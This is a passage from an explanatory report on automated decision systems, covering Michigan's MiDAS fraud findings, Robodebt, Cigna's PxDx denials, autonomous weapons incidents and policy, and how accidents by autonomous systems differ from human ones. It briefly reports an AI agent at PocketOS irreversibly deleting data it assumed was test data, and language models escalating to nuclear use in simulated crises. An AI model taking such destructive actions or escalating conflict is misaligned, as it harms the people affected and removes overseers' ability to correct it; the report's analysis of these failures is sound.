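A person could still owe money after a fraud finding was reversed. The agency said that in most cases, people had received money they were not entitled to but had not meant to cheat. The fraud finding was still a serious error because it carried a penalty.

The gap between 85 and 44 per cent suggests that investigators helped, although the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways. But 44 per cent is still a very high error rate for work checked by a person. An earlier update, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), helps explain it. Of the cases with some staff involvement that the agency had reversed by then, 72 per cent had relied on wages averaged over a quarter. An employer's quarterly total doesn't show which weeks a person worked, so averaging can make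 it look as though someone was earning while claiming benefits. The US Department of Labor later disallowed the practice. A reviewer who accepted this rule would have approved the wrong finding however long they spent on it.

The volume was also more manageable than the totals suggest. The 40,195 findings that the computer made alone come to about 83 per working day. Checking each for five minutes would have taken less than one full-time employee's hours. A proper fraud inquiry takes longer, because someone has to contact the claimant and consider their intent. But even at two hours per case, the agency would have needed only about 21 people, and it could also have made fewer accusations.

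The automatic findings went on for 22 months. The agency took another two years to finish its review and was then still refunding more than $20.8 million. People outside the system brought the problem to light, including claimants who appealed and sued, state auditors and a member of Congress. In February 2016 the state auditor found that only 8 per cent of fraud findings had survived an appeal, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017).

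### Robodebt

Australia's government made a similar mistake with a whole year's income. Its welfare agency compared the income people had reported while claiming benefits with tax office records. When a difference went unexplained, the agency calculated a debt from averaged income, according to Services Australia, as the agency is now called.

Suppose someone earned A$1,000 a week for the first 26 weeks of the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other 26, correctly reporting no income. The tax office records A$26,000 for the year. Averaging spreads this over all 52 weeks at A$500 a week, so the person appears to have hidden that amount every week of the claim. Catherine Holmes, who led the royal commission on the scheme, called the method "patently unreliable" in a preface reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023).

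Between July 2015 and November 2019, the Robodebt scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business. The New Daily (2023) reported that the government had wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people. A later government put the number of victims at more than 500,000 (Prime Minister of Australia, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*). These counts probably differ because some include everyone who received a debt and others only those who paid.

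There is no error rate for Robodebt that can be compared with Michigan's. According to a summary of the report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, the government reduced every debt based wholly or partly on averaging to zero in 2020. By that standard all of these debts were wrong, but the government's decision does not show how many people had been overpaid.

*Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by Australia's financial regulator, APRA, notes that the Robodebt scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016. The government continued the scheme for nearly three more years, until it lost a case in the Federal Court. Most of the time taken to correct the error passed after people had noticed and explained it.

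### 1.2 seconds at Cigna

In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, described a system at the American health insurer Cigna called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". The software checks whether the patient's diagnosis is on a list of those for which Cigna considers the billed test or treatment necessary. If it isn't, a doctor employed by Cigna signs the denial.

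According to internal records, Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours altogether. At five minutes per claim, the work would have taken 25,000 hours, enough to occupy roughly 78 doctors full-time for the two months. One doctor rejected 121,000 claims in January and February. A former Cigna doctor told reporters that it took ten seconds to submit 50 denials at once, so 1.2 seconds is probably an average over batches, and doctors may not have looked at any single claim for that long.

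Cigna disputes much of this. The Cigna Group's *The Facts about Cigna Healthcare's Claims Review Process* makes the following points:

- PxDx covers about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, and Cigna automatically pays 94 per cent of the claims that go through it.
- Denials through PxDx amount to less than 1 per cent of all Cigna's claims.
- The review takes place after treatment, so nobody goes without care, and doctors in Cigna's network should not bill the patient for a denied claim.
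- A doctor's office can resubmit a denied claim with a corrected code, or appeal.

Cigna called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), filed in a lawsuit that patients brought against it, but gave no other figure. The company said its doctors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the relevant policy and other basic information before approving a denial. In its answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) also denied that PxDx was an "algorithm", though a program that compares codes with a list is an algorithm in the usual sense of the word.

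The 94 per cent figure is compatible with ProPublica's count of 300,000 denials in two months. If those denials were 6 per cent of the claims reviewed, the system handled about 5 million claims. At that volume, even a low denial rate can produce far more denials than a few doctors can read.

Nobody has published an error rate for PxDx. ProPublica reported that a congressional committee's letter cited a reversal rate of about 80 per cent for Cigna's refusals to approve care in advance. But those refusals went through a different process, and the people who challenge a decision are not a random sample.

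ProPublica followed the case of Nick van Terheyden, a doctor who had a $350 blood test for vitamin D deficiency in autumn 2021. Cigna refused to pay for it. On appeal, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency. An independent reviewer overturned the refusal in late June 2022, seven months after the test. Cigna's system had been running for more than a decade before journalists described it.

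The lawsuit is unresolved. In the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), the judge rejected Cigna's argument that a medical director who merely "pushes the button" makes the decision. He was ruling on whether the case could proceed, so he assumed that the patients' account was true. The two sides were still gathering evidence when they filed a *Joint Stipulation* (2026) in August 2026.

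### Months to respond, and little to see

A pedestrian has a second or two to recognise that an automated car is making a mistake. Someone who receives a letter about a debt or a refused claim may have months, but the letter describes only one case, and one wrong decision looks like a clerical slip or the recipient's own mistake. Only someone who can compare many cases can see the pattern that would expose a faulty rule.

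The letter may not explain how the organisation reached its decision either. Northern Express describes the case of Martin, a Michigan woman who was paid every two weeks for a part-time job and reported half of each payment as her weekly income. Her employer had reported what she actually earned each week, and MiDAS classed the mismatch as fraud. She fought the finding for a year and a half and learned the details only at the end. The state auditor found that other people missed the deadline to appeal because the agency failed to notify them properly in 2014.

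Even the people suing Cigna had trouble telling whether PxDx had handled their insurance claims. The judge dismissed three of the six patients from the legal claims about PxDx because Cigna's evidence, which they could not counter, indicated that it had not used the system on them. A fourth, Randall Rentsch, said he had learned of PxDx from the 2023 article, although he also said a denial letter had mentioned it in 2016. (Cigna denies sending that letter.) The judge ruled that two of his three claims came too late, because the time limit had started running years before the article.

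Appeals could reveal the pattern if enough of them reached the same place. Cigna estimated that only 5 per cent of people would appeal a PxDx denial, which is understandable when the bill is a few hundred dollars. Those who do appeal may go to the insurer, then to one of several outside reviewers, who rules only on that patient's case. In Australia, many tribunal decisions rejected income averaging, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. Each decision could settle one person's debt while the agency kept sending letters to everyone else.

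Only the organisation that runs the system holds all the cases, and it may have little reason to search them for errors. Ron Howrigon, a former Cigna executive who was not involved in creating PxDx, described an insurer's reasoning to ProPublica: "Why not just deny them all and see which ones come back on appeal?"

### How much of the harm came from speed?

The number of decisions a faulty system makes each week is only one of three factors in how many people it harms. The total is roughly that number multiplied by the share of decisions that are wrong and by the number of weeks until someone stops the system.

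Robodebt's error rate came from its averaging rule, which would have been just as unlawful if clerks had applied it by hand. A slower office could also have shifted the burden of proof by demanding old payslips. Normally an agency that claims a debt has to show that it exists. Under Robodebt, people had to explain differences in income from as long ago as the 2010–11 financial year, and if they couldn't, the agency used the average.

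But a slow office would have demanded them from fewer people. Robodebt reached 400,000 people over about 226 weeks, or nearly 1,800 a week. An office that could process 100 a week would have reached about 23,000 in the same period. It might also have stopped sooner, since staff who handled each file would have met the people who objected. The government's response to three years of criticism makes that doubtful, though.

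At Cigna, speed also changed which claims were worth denying. Former executives told ProPublica that an ordinary denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so it was cheaper to pay small claims without looking at them. Bulk denials removed that cost. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the PxDx list and estimated that it would turn down 17,800 claims a year that it had previously paid, saving about $2.4 million. That is about $135 per claim, less than an individual review would have cost. Without a fast process, Cigna would probably not have denied these claims, whether or not the denials were correct.

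Giving Cigna's doctors more time would not have corrected every mistake. The doctor who considered van Terheyden's appeal referred to his medical records, but the independent reviewer still rejected that doctor's conclusion.

### Experiments on wrong advice

If reviewers miss a computer's errors because volume leaves them too little time, they should catch more when they have longer. Charvi Rastogi, Yunfeng Zhang, Dennis Wei and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Deciding Fast and Slow*. They asked people recruited online to predict whether students would pass or fail a course, showed them an AI model's prediction, and gave them between 10 and 25 seconds for each student. When the model was wrong, participants with more time were more likely to disagree with it. This supports the idea that people start from the machine's answer and need time to move away from it. However, the study tested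 a narrow range of times, and the participants had nothing to lose.

The effect of time pressure also depends on the person and the form of the advice. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Siddharth Swaroop, Zana Buçinca, Krzysztof Gajos and colleagues (2024) had people solve logic puzzles with several forms of AI help. Time pressure changed which form was most useful, and people who tended to over-rely on the AI used the help differently from those who didn't.

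Experts also follow wrong advice. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, gave 27 radiologists 50 breast scans, each with a suggested category that the radiologists believed came from an AI system. The suggestion was wrong for 12 of the scans. The least experienced radiologists chose the right category about 80 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20 per cent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82 and 45 per cent. The experiment did not vary the time available, but it shows that a wrong suggestion can make trained people much less accurate even when they have the whole image to look at. Cigna's doctors had less to look at, which the company itself described as codes and basic information.

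A human check can even make good decisions worse. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did slightly worse on average than the better of the two working alone (a standardised difference of −0.23). Combining them tended to help when the person was better at the task and to hurt when the AI was better. Reviewers are therefore most useful when they know something the system does not, such as what a claimant says on the phone. Michigan's agency had reached the claimant and learned something new in 15 per cent of the reversals it had made by May 2017.

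None of these experiments closely resembles the job of a doctor who signs thousands of denials a day for years. Extra seconds probably help a reviewer who has useful information and is free to disagree, but how much they would help in that job is unknown.

### What checking a sample can find

An organisation that can't check every decision properly can check a few hundred chosen at random. This works well for common errors, because the precision of the estimated error rate depends on how many cases people check and hardly at all on how many decisions the system has made. If Michigan's agency had spent two hours on each of 100 random findings, one employee could have finished in five weeks. With a true error rate of 85 per cent, the sample would very probably have contained between 78 and 92 wrong findings, so the agency could have known in 2013 about the errors it reported in 2017.

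Rare errors take many more checks to find. If a share p of decisions is wrong, the chance that a random sample of n decisions contains at least one error is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If one decision in 100 is wrong, about 300 checks give a 95 per cent chance of finding an error. If one in 10,000 is wrong, the same chance requires about 30,000 checks, and a system that makes 100,000 decisions a day would make about ten such errors in that time.

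An error can also affect everyone in a small group yet barely change the overall error rate. Suppose a program gets every case wrong for people with an unusual pay schedule, who make up 0.5 per cent of claimants. A random sample of 300 claimants has a 22 per cent chance of including none of them. Drawing extra cases from that group solves the problem, but only if someone already suspects that the program gets those cases wrong.

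The reviewers also need a standard independent of the system's. If they had averaged quarterly wages as MiDAS did, they would have agreed with it and reported that it was accurate. Reviewers who sample only refusals, or only fraud findings, also can't find claims that the system wrongly paid.

Appeals are a poor substitute for a random sample, since people who appeal may have stronger cases or more help than those who don't. In Michigan, appeals would still have given fair warning. On appeal, 92 per cent of fraud findings failed, close to the 85 per cent of the computer's unappealed findings that the agency later reversed.

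Checking a sample helps people whose cases are outside it only when someone uses the result to reopen those cases. If reviewers need a week to check their sample, a system that makes 100,000 decisions a day will have made another 700,000 by the time they finish, and those decisions will take effect unless the organisation holds them back until the check is done.

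## Could automated weapons do serious harm before commanders intervene?

Nobody can undo a missile strike, whereas an agency can refund a wrongly collected debt and a hosting company may be able to restore a deleted database. When an automated weapon picks the wrong target, people can usually only prevent the next strike. How many more strikes follow depends on what the weapon carries, how long it keeps searching and whether it needs permission to fire again.

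### Four ways to attack a radar

In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), the defence analyst Paul Scharre compared four weapons that find and destroy radars. He had earlier led the group that drafted the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons. Two of the weapons exist. The HARM is an American missile that homes in on a radar's signal, and the Harpy is an Israeli weapon that circles over an area until it detects a radar, then dives into it. The other two are hypothetical drones that would fire missiles and fly home.

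| Weapon | What a person decides | Time in the air | Targets it can hit | After a first wrong strike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HARM | To fire at a known or likely radar | About 4.5 minutes | One | The operator stops firing HARMs |
| Harpy | To search a wide area | Over 2.5 hours | One | The operator stops launching, but may be unable to recall those in the air |
| Drone that asks permission | To approve each target | Hours | Several | The operator refuses the next target |
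| Drone that does not ask | To send it on a mission | Perhaps 8 to 24 hours | Several | It can continue until it runs out of ammunition |

Suppose all four use the same sensor and software, with a fault that makes them mistake friendly or civilian equipment for an enemy radar. A HARM will hit the wrong target only if one lies in the small area its sensor covers during its short flight. A Harpy can search a much wider area for hours, which gives it more chances to misidentify something, but it can destroy only one object. The drone that attacks without human permission can make the same mistake repeatedly, perhaps over thousands of miles. Its damage potential, the harm it could do before a person can correct it, is the largest of the four even if its warheads are no bigger.

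A hypothetical example shows how these factors combine. Suppose the drone carries six missiles and fires one at a wrong target every half-hour. It makes four wrong strikes if its commanders take two hours to discover the fault and stop it, and two if they take one hour. But if it finds a wrong target every ten seconds, it fires all six missiles within a minute, so stopping it after one hour instead of two makes no difference, and only its ammunition limits the harm. Fifty drones with the same fault would make 200 wrong strikes in the two-hour case and 300 in the ten-second case, which is why Scharre wants militaries to add up the damage potential of all identical weapons in use at the same time.

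He compares how bad failures could be, and allows that an autonomous weapon might fail less often than one under human control. A weapon that fails a tenth as often but does twenty times the harm each time is twice as harmful on average. His comparison also assumes that the person who approves each target has enough information to refuse a bad one. In 2003, the crews of a missile system already in service often lacked that information.

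### Patriot, 2003

The Patriot is an American ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. Its computer classifies each object on the radar, largely by how it moves, and the crew can approve each launch or let the system fire automatically. During the invasion of Iraq, Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen.

The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March. According to the board of inquiry findings that the UK Ministry of Defence published in 2004, the Patriot's computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, because it was descending fast towards the battery. The criteria for this classification covered many such missiles from around the world, rather than just the ones Iraq was likely to have.

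The crew had about one minute to decide, more than twenty times as long as an average driver needs to take over from automation, but they had little to check. They sent the aircraft an electronic request to identify itself and got no reply, probably because the Tornado's equipment had failed. The battery was not loaded with the codes for a second, simpler form of identification. Much of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it had only a relayed link to other units and could not easily compare its radar picture with theirs. Everything the crew could see agreed with the computer, and they fired in what they believed was self-defence.

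The board found that the crew were fully trained but had learned to recognise generic threats rather than false alarms. It also concluded that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Waiting would have helped by giving the computer more data, even if the crew thought no faster.

A day or so later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot took the radar for an enemy's and destroyed it with a missile, but nobody was hurt. On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. The US military's investigation found that the system had misidentified the jet as an Iraqi ballistic missile. According to Scharre's 2018 book *Army of None*, an officer ordered the launchers to be made ready without meaning to order an attack, but the system was in automatic mode and fired as soon as they were ready.

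The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's performance in 2005. It found that the system operated largely automatically and that crews had learned to trust it, an approach suited to heavy missile attacks. But Patriots engaged only nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions. If the system had mistaken one flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would have produced about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones. The board recommended giving operators more control, which would require changes to software, displays and training.

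### The USS Vincennes

People can make the same kind of mistake when the machine's data are right. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats, and its crew believed an Iranian F-14 fighter was coming to attack.

The US Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared the crew's reports with recordings from Aegis, the ship's combat system. The airliner had taken off from an airport that military aircraft also used. It was transmitting a civilian identification code, but a crew member reported a military code, which the equipment had probably picked up from another aircraft on the ground. Others then reported that the airliner was descending and speeding up. The recordings showed it above 12,000 feet and still climbing.

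The captain decided to fire less than four minutes after he first heard of a possible threat and about seven minutes after the airliner took off. He had planned to fire earlier but let the airliner come closer. The delay did not help because his crew kept giving him wrong information. The ship repeatedly sent radio warnings, but most were on a military frequency that the airliner could not receive.

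Fogarty's team suggested that stress and a fixed expectation of attack had led the crew to distort what they saw. The displays made this easier because they did not directly show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so someone had to compare successive readings during a battle. The commander of a nearby frigate, the USS Sides, later wrote that he had judged the same aircraft to be no threat.

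A more automated ship might still have shot down the airliner, depending on the rules in its software. The Patriot crew accepted a wrong classification, while the Vincennes crew misread correct data. Both crews had minutes or less to decide and believed that waiting might kill them.

### When waiting costs lives

The Vincennes crew had good reason to fear waiting too long. Fourteen months earlier, in May 1987, an Iraqi aircraft fired two missiles at an American frigate, the USS Stark, in the Persian Gulf. The crew had tracked the aircraft but did not fire in defence, and 37 sailors died. The Stark carried a Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that can find and shoot at incoming missiles without a person choosing each one, but the crew had left it on standby.

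The strongest case for letting weapons fire at machine speed is the defence of ships against low-flying missiles. A radar 20 metres above the sea can first detect a missile flying at 5 metres when it is about 28 kilometres away. At 300 metres per second, the missile arrives in about 90 seconds, and one three times as fast arrives in 30. The ship needs part of that time to track the missile and for its defensive fire to reach it. If eight missiles come at once and an officer spends 15 seconds approving each response, the last approval comes after two minutes, when even the slower missiles have already hit.

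One approval for the whole attack would be fast enough. In practice, navies let a commander switch on an automatic mode when an attack seems likely, while someone watches and can switch it off. The mode targets only objects coming towards the ship, so a mistake is less likely to spread than with a drone searching a wide area. But it could still shoot down an aircraft that flies the way a missile would, as the Tornado did. Crews therefore need to notice when friendly aircraft greatly outnumber missiles and turn the mode off.

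### Twenty seconds for a target

Some decisions to attack are less urgent than missile defence, which leaves no time for careful checks. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham, writing for the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that the Israeli army had used an AI system called Lavender to identify suspected members of Palestinian armed groups in Gaza. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told him that Lavender had at one stage marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants.

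One officer described approving dozens of strikes a day, spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. At that pace, fifty approvals would have taken about 17 minutes. The officers also said that early in the war, a manual check of several hundred names found the system right about 90 per cent of the time, and the army then approved wide use of its lists. If that rate held for all 37,000 people on the list, about 3,700 were wrongly marked, though the army did not attack everyone listed.

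The Israeli military denied the central claim, saying that it did not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one, and that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It also said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently and confirm that an attack was lawful. Outsiders can't settle the dispute, because the officers are anonymous and the military has not released its records. The two accounts are also partly compatible, since officers under pressure to produce targets may not carry out an independent examination even when the rules require one.

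If the officers' account is accurate, the short checks resemble those at Cigna more than those at the Patriot battery. The officers said that the army often struck people at home at night, so there were usually hours to examine the evidence. They also said that some strikes hit houses the target had already left because nobody checked again before the bomb fell.

### How a "flash war" could start

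So far the errors have involved one side's weapons. Some strategists worry more about two sides' automated weapons reacting to each other, as trading programs did in the Flash Crash of 2010. They call the result a flash war. The argument runs like this:

1. Each side fears that the other will shoot first, so it lets its machines respond without waiting for a person. Neither wants to be the slower one.
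2. The rival systems have never met. Each side keeps its software secret, so neither can test how the two will behave together.
3. One system misreads a manoeuvre, a sensor fault or a warning shot, and fires.
4. The other fires back automatically, and the first treats this as confirmation that it is under attack.
5. By the time leaders learn what has happened, people have died on both sides, and backing down has become harder than it would have been before the first shot.

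Scharre describes how an autonomous weapon might fire the first shot in a war. A Harpy destroys itself when it attacks, so nobody launches one without meaning to use force. A reusable drone, however, can patrol a tense border for weeks. If it is armed and may choose its own targets, its owners have also delegated the decision to start a war.

Whether such an exchange grows depends on g, the average number of automatic strikes made in reply to each strike. If g is 0.8, one mistaken strike leads to about five strikes in total, counting the original, and the exchange dies out. If g is 1.5, the tenth round of replies alone contains about 58 strikes, and with 30 seconds between rounds, it comes five minutes after the original strike. Military planners can keep g low, for instance by letting a weapon shoot down an incoming missile but not attack whoever launched it.

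There are other reasons to doubt that a whole war could start this fast. Share orders cross a market in a fraction of a second, but a cruise missile flying at 250 metres per second needs more than 13 minutes to travel 200 kilometres. The danger is greater where forces are close together, or in attacks on computer networks, which involve no flight time. Leaders may also be more willing to overlook the loss of a machine. When Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in June 2019, President Trump approved a retaliatory strike and then called it off, saying that the expected deaths were out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. He could do this because a person still controlled the response. However, two countries at war have no equivalent of a stock exchange, which can halt trading for everyone.

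The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, tested part of the argument in a war game, which Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues described in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). The players acted out a future crisis in East Asia between China and the United States and its allies, all of which had many autonomous weapons. Players could choose how much freedom to give their machines, and some gave them more to show resolve. This suggests that a government might loosen control during a crisis even if it doesn't need the speed. Wong and colleagues reported that the speed of the autonomous systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. Because this was one game about imagined weapons, and people had to decide how those weapons would behave, it illustrates how a flash war might happen but is weak evidence of how likely one is.

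Researchers have since put AI models in the place of the leaders. Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues (2024) had five language models each run simulations with eight fictional countries over 14 turns, and all five tended to escalate. In 2026 Kenneth Payne of King's College London reported that three newer models had used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of 21 simulated crises. These games are a reason not to hand such decisions to language models, but they don't test the flash-war argument, because the models took turns and no human leaders were struggling to keep up.

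### US policy

The Pentagon's current rule, Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), says weapons must let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", as quoted in AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026). The appropriate level can vary with the weapon and the situation. The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each target.

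The directive also addresses damage potential, though it doesn't use the term. A weapon should finish its attacks within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or ask for instructions. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons twice, before development and again before use. Systems that defend a ship or base against sudden or massed attacks are exempt from these reviews if a person supervises them and they target objects rather than people. The exemption allows for the speed that missile defence needs, but it does not cover drones that search for targets.

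CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the defence secretary 90 days to update the directive and required him to review it every year. The deadline passed on 3 September, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December.

The Pentagon's doctrine on choosing targets, which it revised without announcement in April 2026, suggests where the policy may be heading. According to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV, the new text anticipates "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" replacing systems that wait for a person to start. It says that the speed of future warfare and rivals' progress in AI may require "completely autonomous systems", which is the first step of the flash-war argument, but it also warns of serious moral and legal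 dilemmas. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets on its own. Both statements can be true, because the official was describing the present and the doctrine describes a possible future.

Some military AI systems may not be continuously monitored once they are in use. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, published a survey of ten officials, each working on a different military AI project. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Some of the ten projects were at an early stage, and they were a small sample of more than 300 projects. But the Pentagon's guidelines encourage such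 monitoring, and the office that teaches staff about them had filled only three of its ten posts by February.

The Pentagon plans to buy and use far more of these weapons. It intends to create an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer by 1 October 2027, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported in December that an internal memo had set the first deadlines for this work. At least one supplier has tried to limit how its products are used. AP reports that Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out using its models in fully autonomous weapons, while Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth insisted that the company allow any use the Pentagon considered lawful. The dispute went to court.

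### International negotiations

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. Countries have discussed them for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement with 128 members. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026.

A review conference in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 without a binding treaty. Members agreed instead that a group of government experts would spend two years developing an "instrument" and would recommend whether it should be binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a significant achievement and said a binding treaty was still possible. WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots but no firm* reports that the campaign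 group Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate".

About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. In a UN General Assembly committee in October, 163 states had backed a resolution calling for negotiations. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a treaty that bans weapons that behave unpredictably or directly target people, and restricts the rest. Such a ban could still allow supervised missile defence, where the speed argument for automation is strongest. But the convention's members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block whatever the experts propose in 2028.

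## How do accidents caused by autonomous systems differ from those caused by people?

A treaty on autonomous weapons would rest on the idea that their accidents differ from soldiers' accidents in some way that calls for separate rules. Driverless taxis and trading programs raise the same question, since people also crash cars, ruin databases and shoot at the wrong aircraft. The cases so far suggest five possible differences:

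1. Other people get less warning.
2. The system makes more errors before anyone corrects it.
3. Identical copies fail together.
4. The failure is of a kind that people do not expect.
5. People who respond in a hurry make matters worse.

Each of these fits some accidents well, and each has exceptions.

### Five differences and their exceptions

People outside an autonomous system can't see when its software has misread the scene, so they get little warning, as in the Uber crash that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe. A driver looking at a phone gives no more warning, however. The data on rear-end crashes also don't suggest that Waymo's cars are unusually surprising to other drivers overall.

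The number of errors a system makes before it is corrected depends on how fast it repeats them and how long people take to stop it. Knight Capital's router made millions of trades in 45 minutes, which no clerk could have done. Other automated systems repeat their errors slowly. Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) describes the Therac-25, a computerised radiation machine used to treat cancer in the 1980s. When a technician typed certain commands quickly, the machine could deliver radiation while displaying a message that it had not, so the technician gave another dose. Six patients are known to have received massive overdoses, and the public learned of the accidents nearly two years after the first. The error lasted far longer than Knight's but harmed few people, because the machine treated one patient at a time.

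Software faults normally exist in every copy of a program. Scharre argues that thousands of soldiers, by contrast, are very unlikely to make the same mistake in the same way. Suppose 100 drivers each have a 1 per cent chance of misjudging an unusual junction, independently of one another. On average one driver gets it wrong, and the chance that ten or more do is about one in 13 million. Now suppose 100 cars run the same software, which has a 1 per cent chance of misjudging the junction. The average is still one error, but there is a 99 per cent chance that no car gets it wrong and a 1 per cent chance that all 100 do.

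Scharre gives the example of eight American F-22 fighters on their first deployment to the Pacific. All their onboard computers shut down when they crossed the international date line, and the air force nearly lost the aircraft. The Waymo cars that waited at dark traffic lights in San Francisco are a milder case.

People can share a fault too, if they follow the same rule. Michigan's fraud investigators relied on averaged wages, as the computer did, and approved thousands of wrong findings. Good training also makes people more alike. *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), a paper from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), discusses organisations with unusually good safety records, such as aircraft carrier crews and air traffic control centres. These organisations try to reduce the variation between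 people that Scharre counts as a protection.

When automated systems share a fault, a single repair can fix every copy, whereas no one can correct a bad habit in every human driver overnight. This helps most when the copies encounter the problem one at a time, because the rest can be repaired after the first one fails. The F-22s crossed the date line together, so the first failure came too late to help the others. The repair also has to work, and Waymo's cars drove into a closed work zone even after the company had recalled them for similar failures.

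People often predict what others will do by imagining what they would do themselves, but this works badly for some machines. Scharre describes a study in which image-recognition software identified pictures resembling static or wavy lines as animals and other objects, with more than 99.6 per cent confidence. The researchers had built these images to fool the software, so the study doesn't show how often such errors happen in ordinary use. The Tempe crash is better evidence, because the software discarded Herzberg's earlier positions each time it reclassified her. A person who was unsure whether she was walking or cycling would still have remembered that she was moving.

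Autonomous systems sometimes make the same mistakes as people. The agent at PocketOS assumed that it was deleting test data, a mistake engineers have also made. People also make baffling mistakes. On Air France flight 447, a trained pilot kept pulling the nose up during a stall warning.

Someone who has to act before understanding a fault must guess, and may wrongly switch off the part that still works. This happened at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania, on 28 March 1979. Maintenance work on a clogged pipe interrupted the flow of water that carried heat away from the reactor. The reactor shut down automatically within seconds, but its core was still hot, and backup water could not get through because someone had left valves closed after a test two days earlier. A relief valve opened to lower the pressure and then stuck open, letting cooling water drain away.

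No gauge in the control room directly showed how much cooling water was left. According to Elish, the operators judged the level from an auxiliary tank that stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off emergency pumps that had started automatically. The core went without adequate cooling for more than 16 hours, and over a third of it melted.

A hurried response can also help, even when the person barely understands the problem. The Lion Air pilots kept their aircraft flying for several minutes by repeatedly trimming against MCAS.

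### Slowing the system down

These comparisons do not show how much of the harm came from speed. A rough way to estimate this is to imagine the same error in a system running at a tenth of the speed and ask whether anyone would have prevented the harm.

How the two kinds of accident differ depends partly on how people find out about them. Suppose harm builds up at a rate v, someone notices once it reaches D, and they take a further time r to stop the system. The total harm is then D + vr. Slowing the system tenfold reduces the total to D + vr/10, but the harm done before anyone notices is still D.

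Suppose two firms each lose $25 million at a rate of $1 million a minute. Staff at one firm notice the problem after five minutes and need another 20 to stop the program, while staff at the other take 20 minutes to notice and five to stop it.

| | Loss at full speed | Loss at a tenth of the speed |
|---|---|---|
| Staff notice early but stop it slowly | $25 million | $7 million |
| Staff notice late but stop it quickly | $25 million | $20.5 million |

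Knight Capital resembles the first firm because its staff noticed the trouble early but were slow to stop it. At a tenth of the speed, the router would have built up about $0.7 billion of unwanted positions in the same time, instead of $6.65 billion.

At Three Mile Island, diagnosis mattered more than time. Scharre reports that the main failures and the automatic responses to them all happened within 13 seconds. The operators took eight minutes to find the closed valves in the backup supply, and two hours and 20 minutes to find the relief valve that had stuck open. They had far longer than any driver or pilot in the earlier cases, but their instruments were pointing them towards the wrong remedy. If the plant had run ten times more slowly, they might well have found the stuck valve before the core was badly damaged, but a direct reading of the water level would probably have helped them more.

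At PocketOS, the agent needed only one request to make the deletion, and nobody could cancel it. This mattered more than speed, because a slower deletion would have done the same damage.

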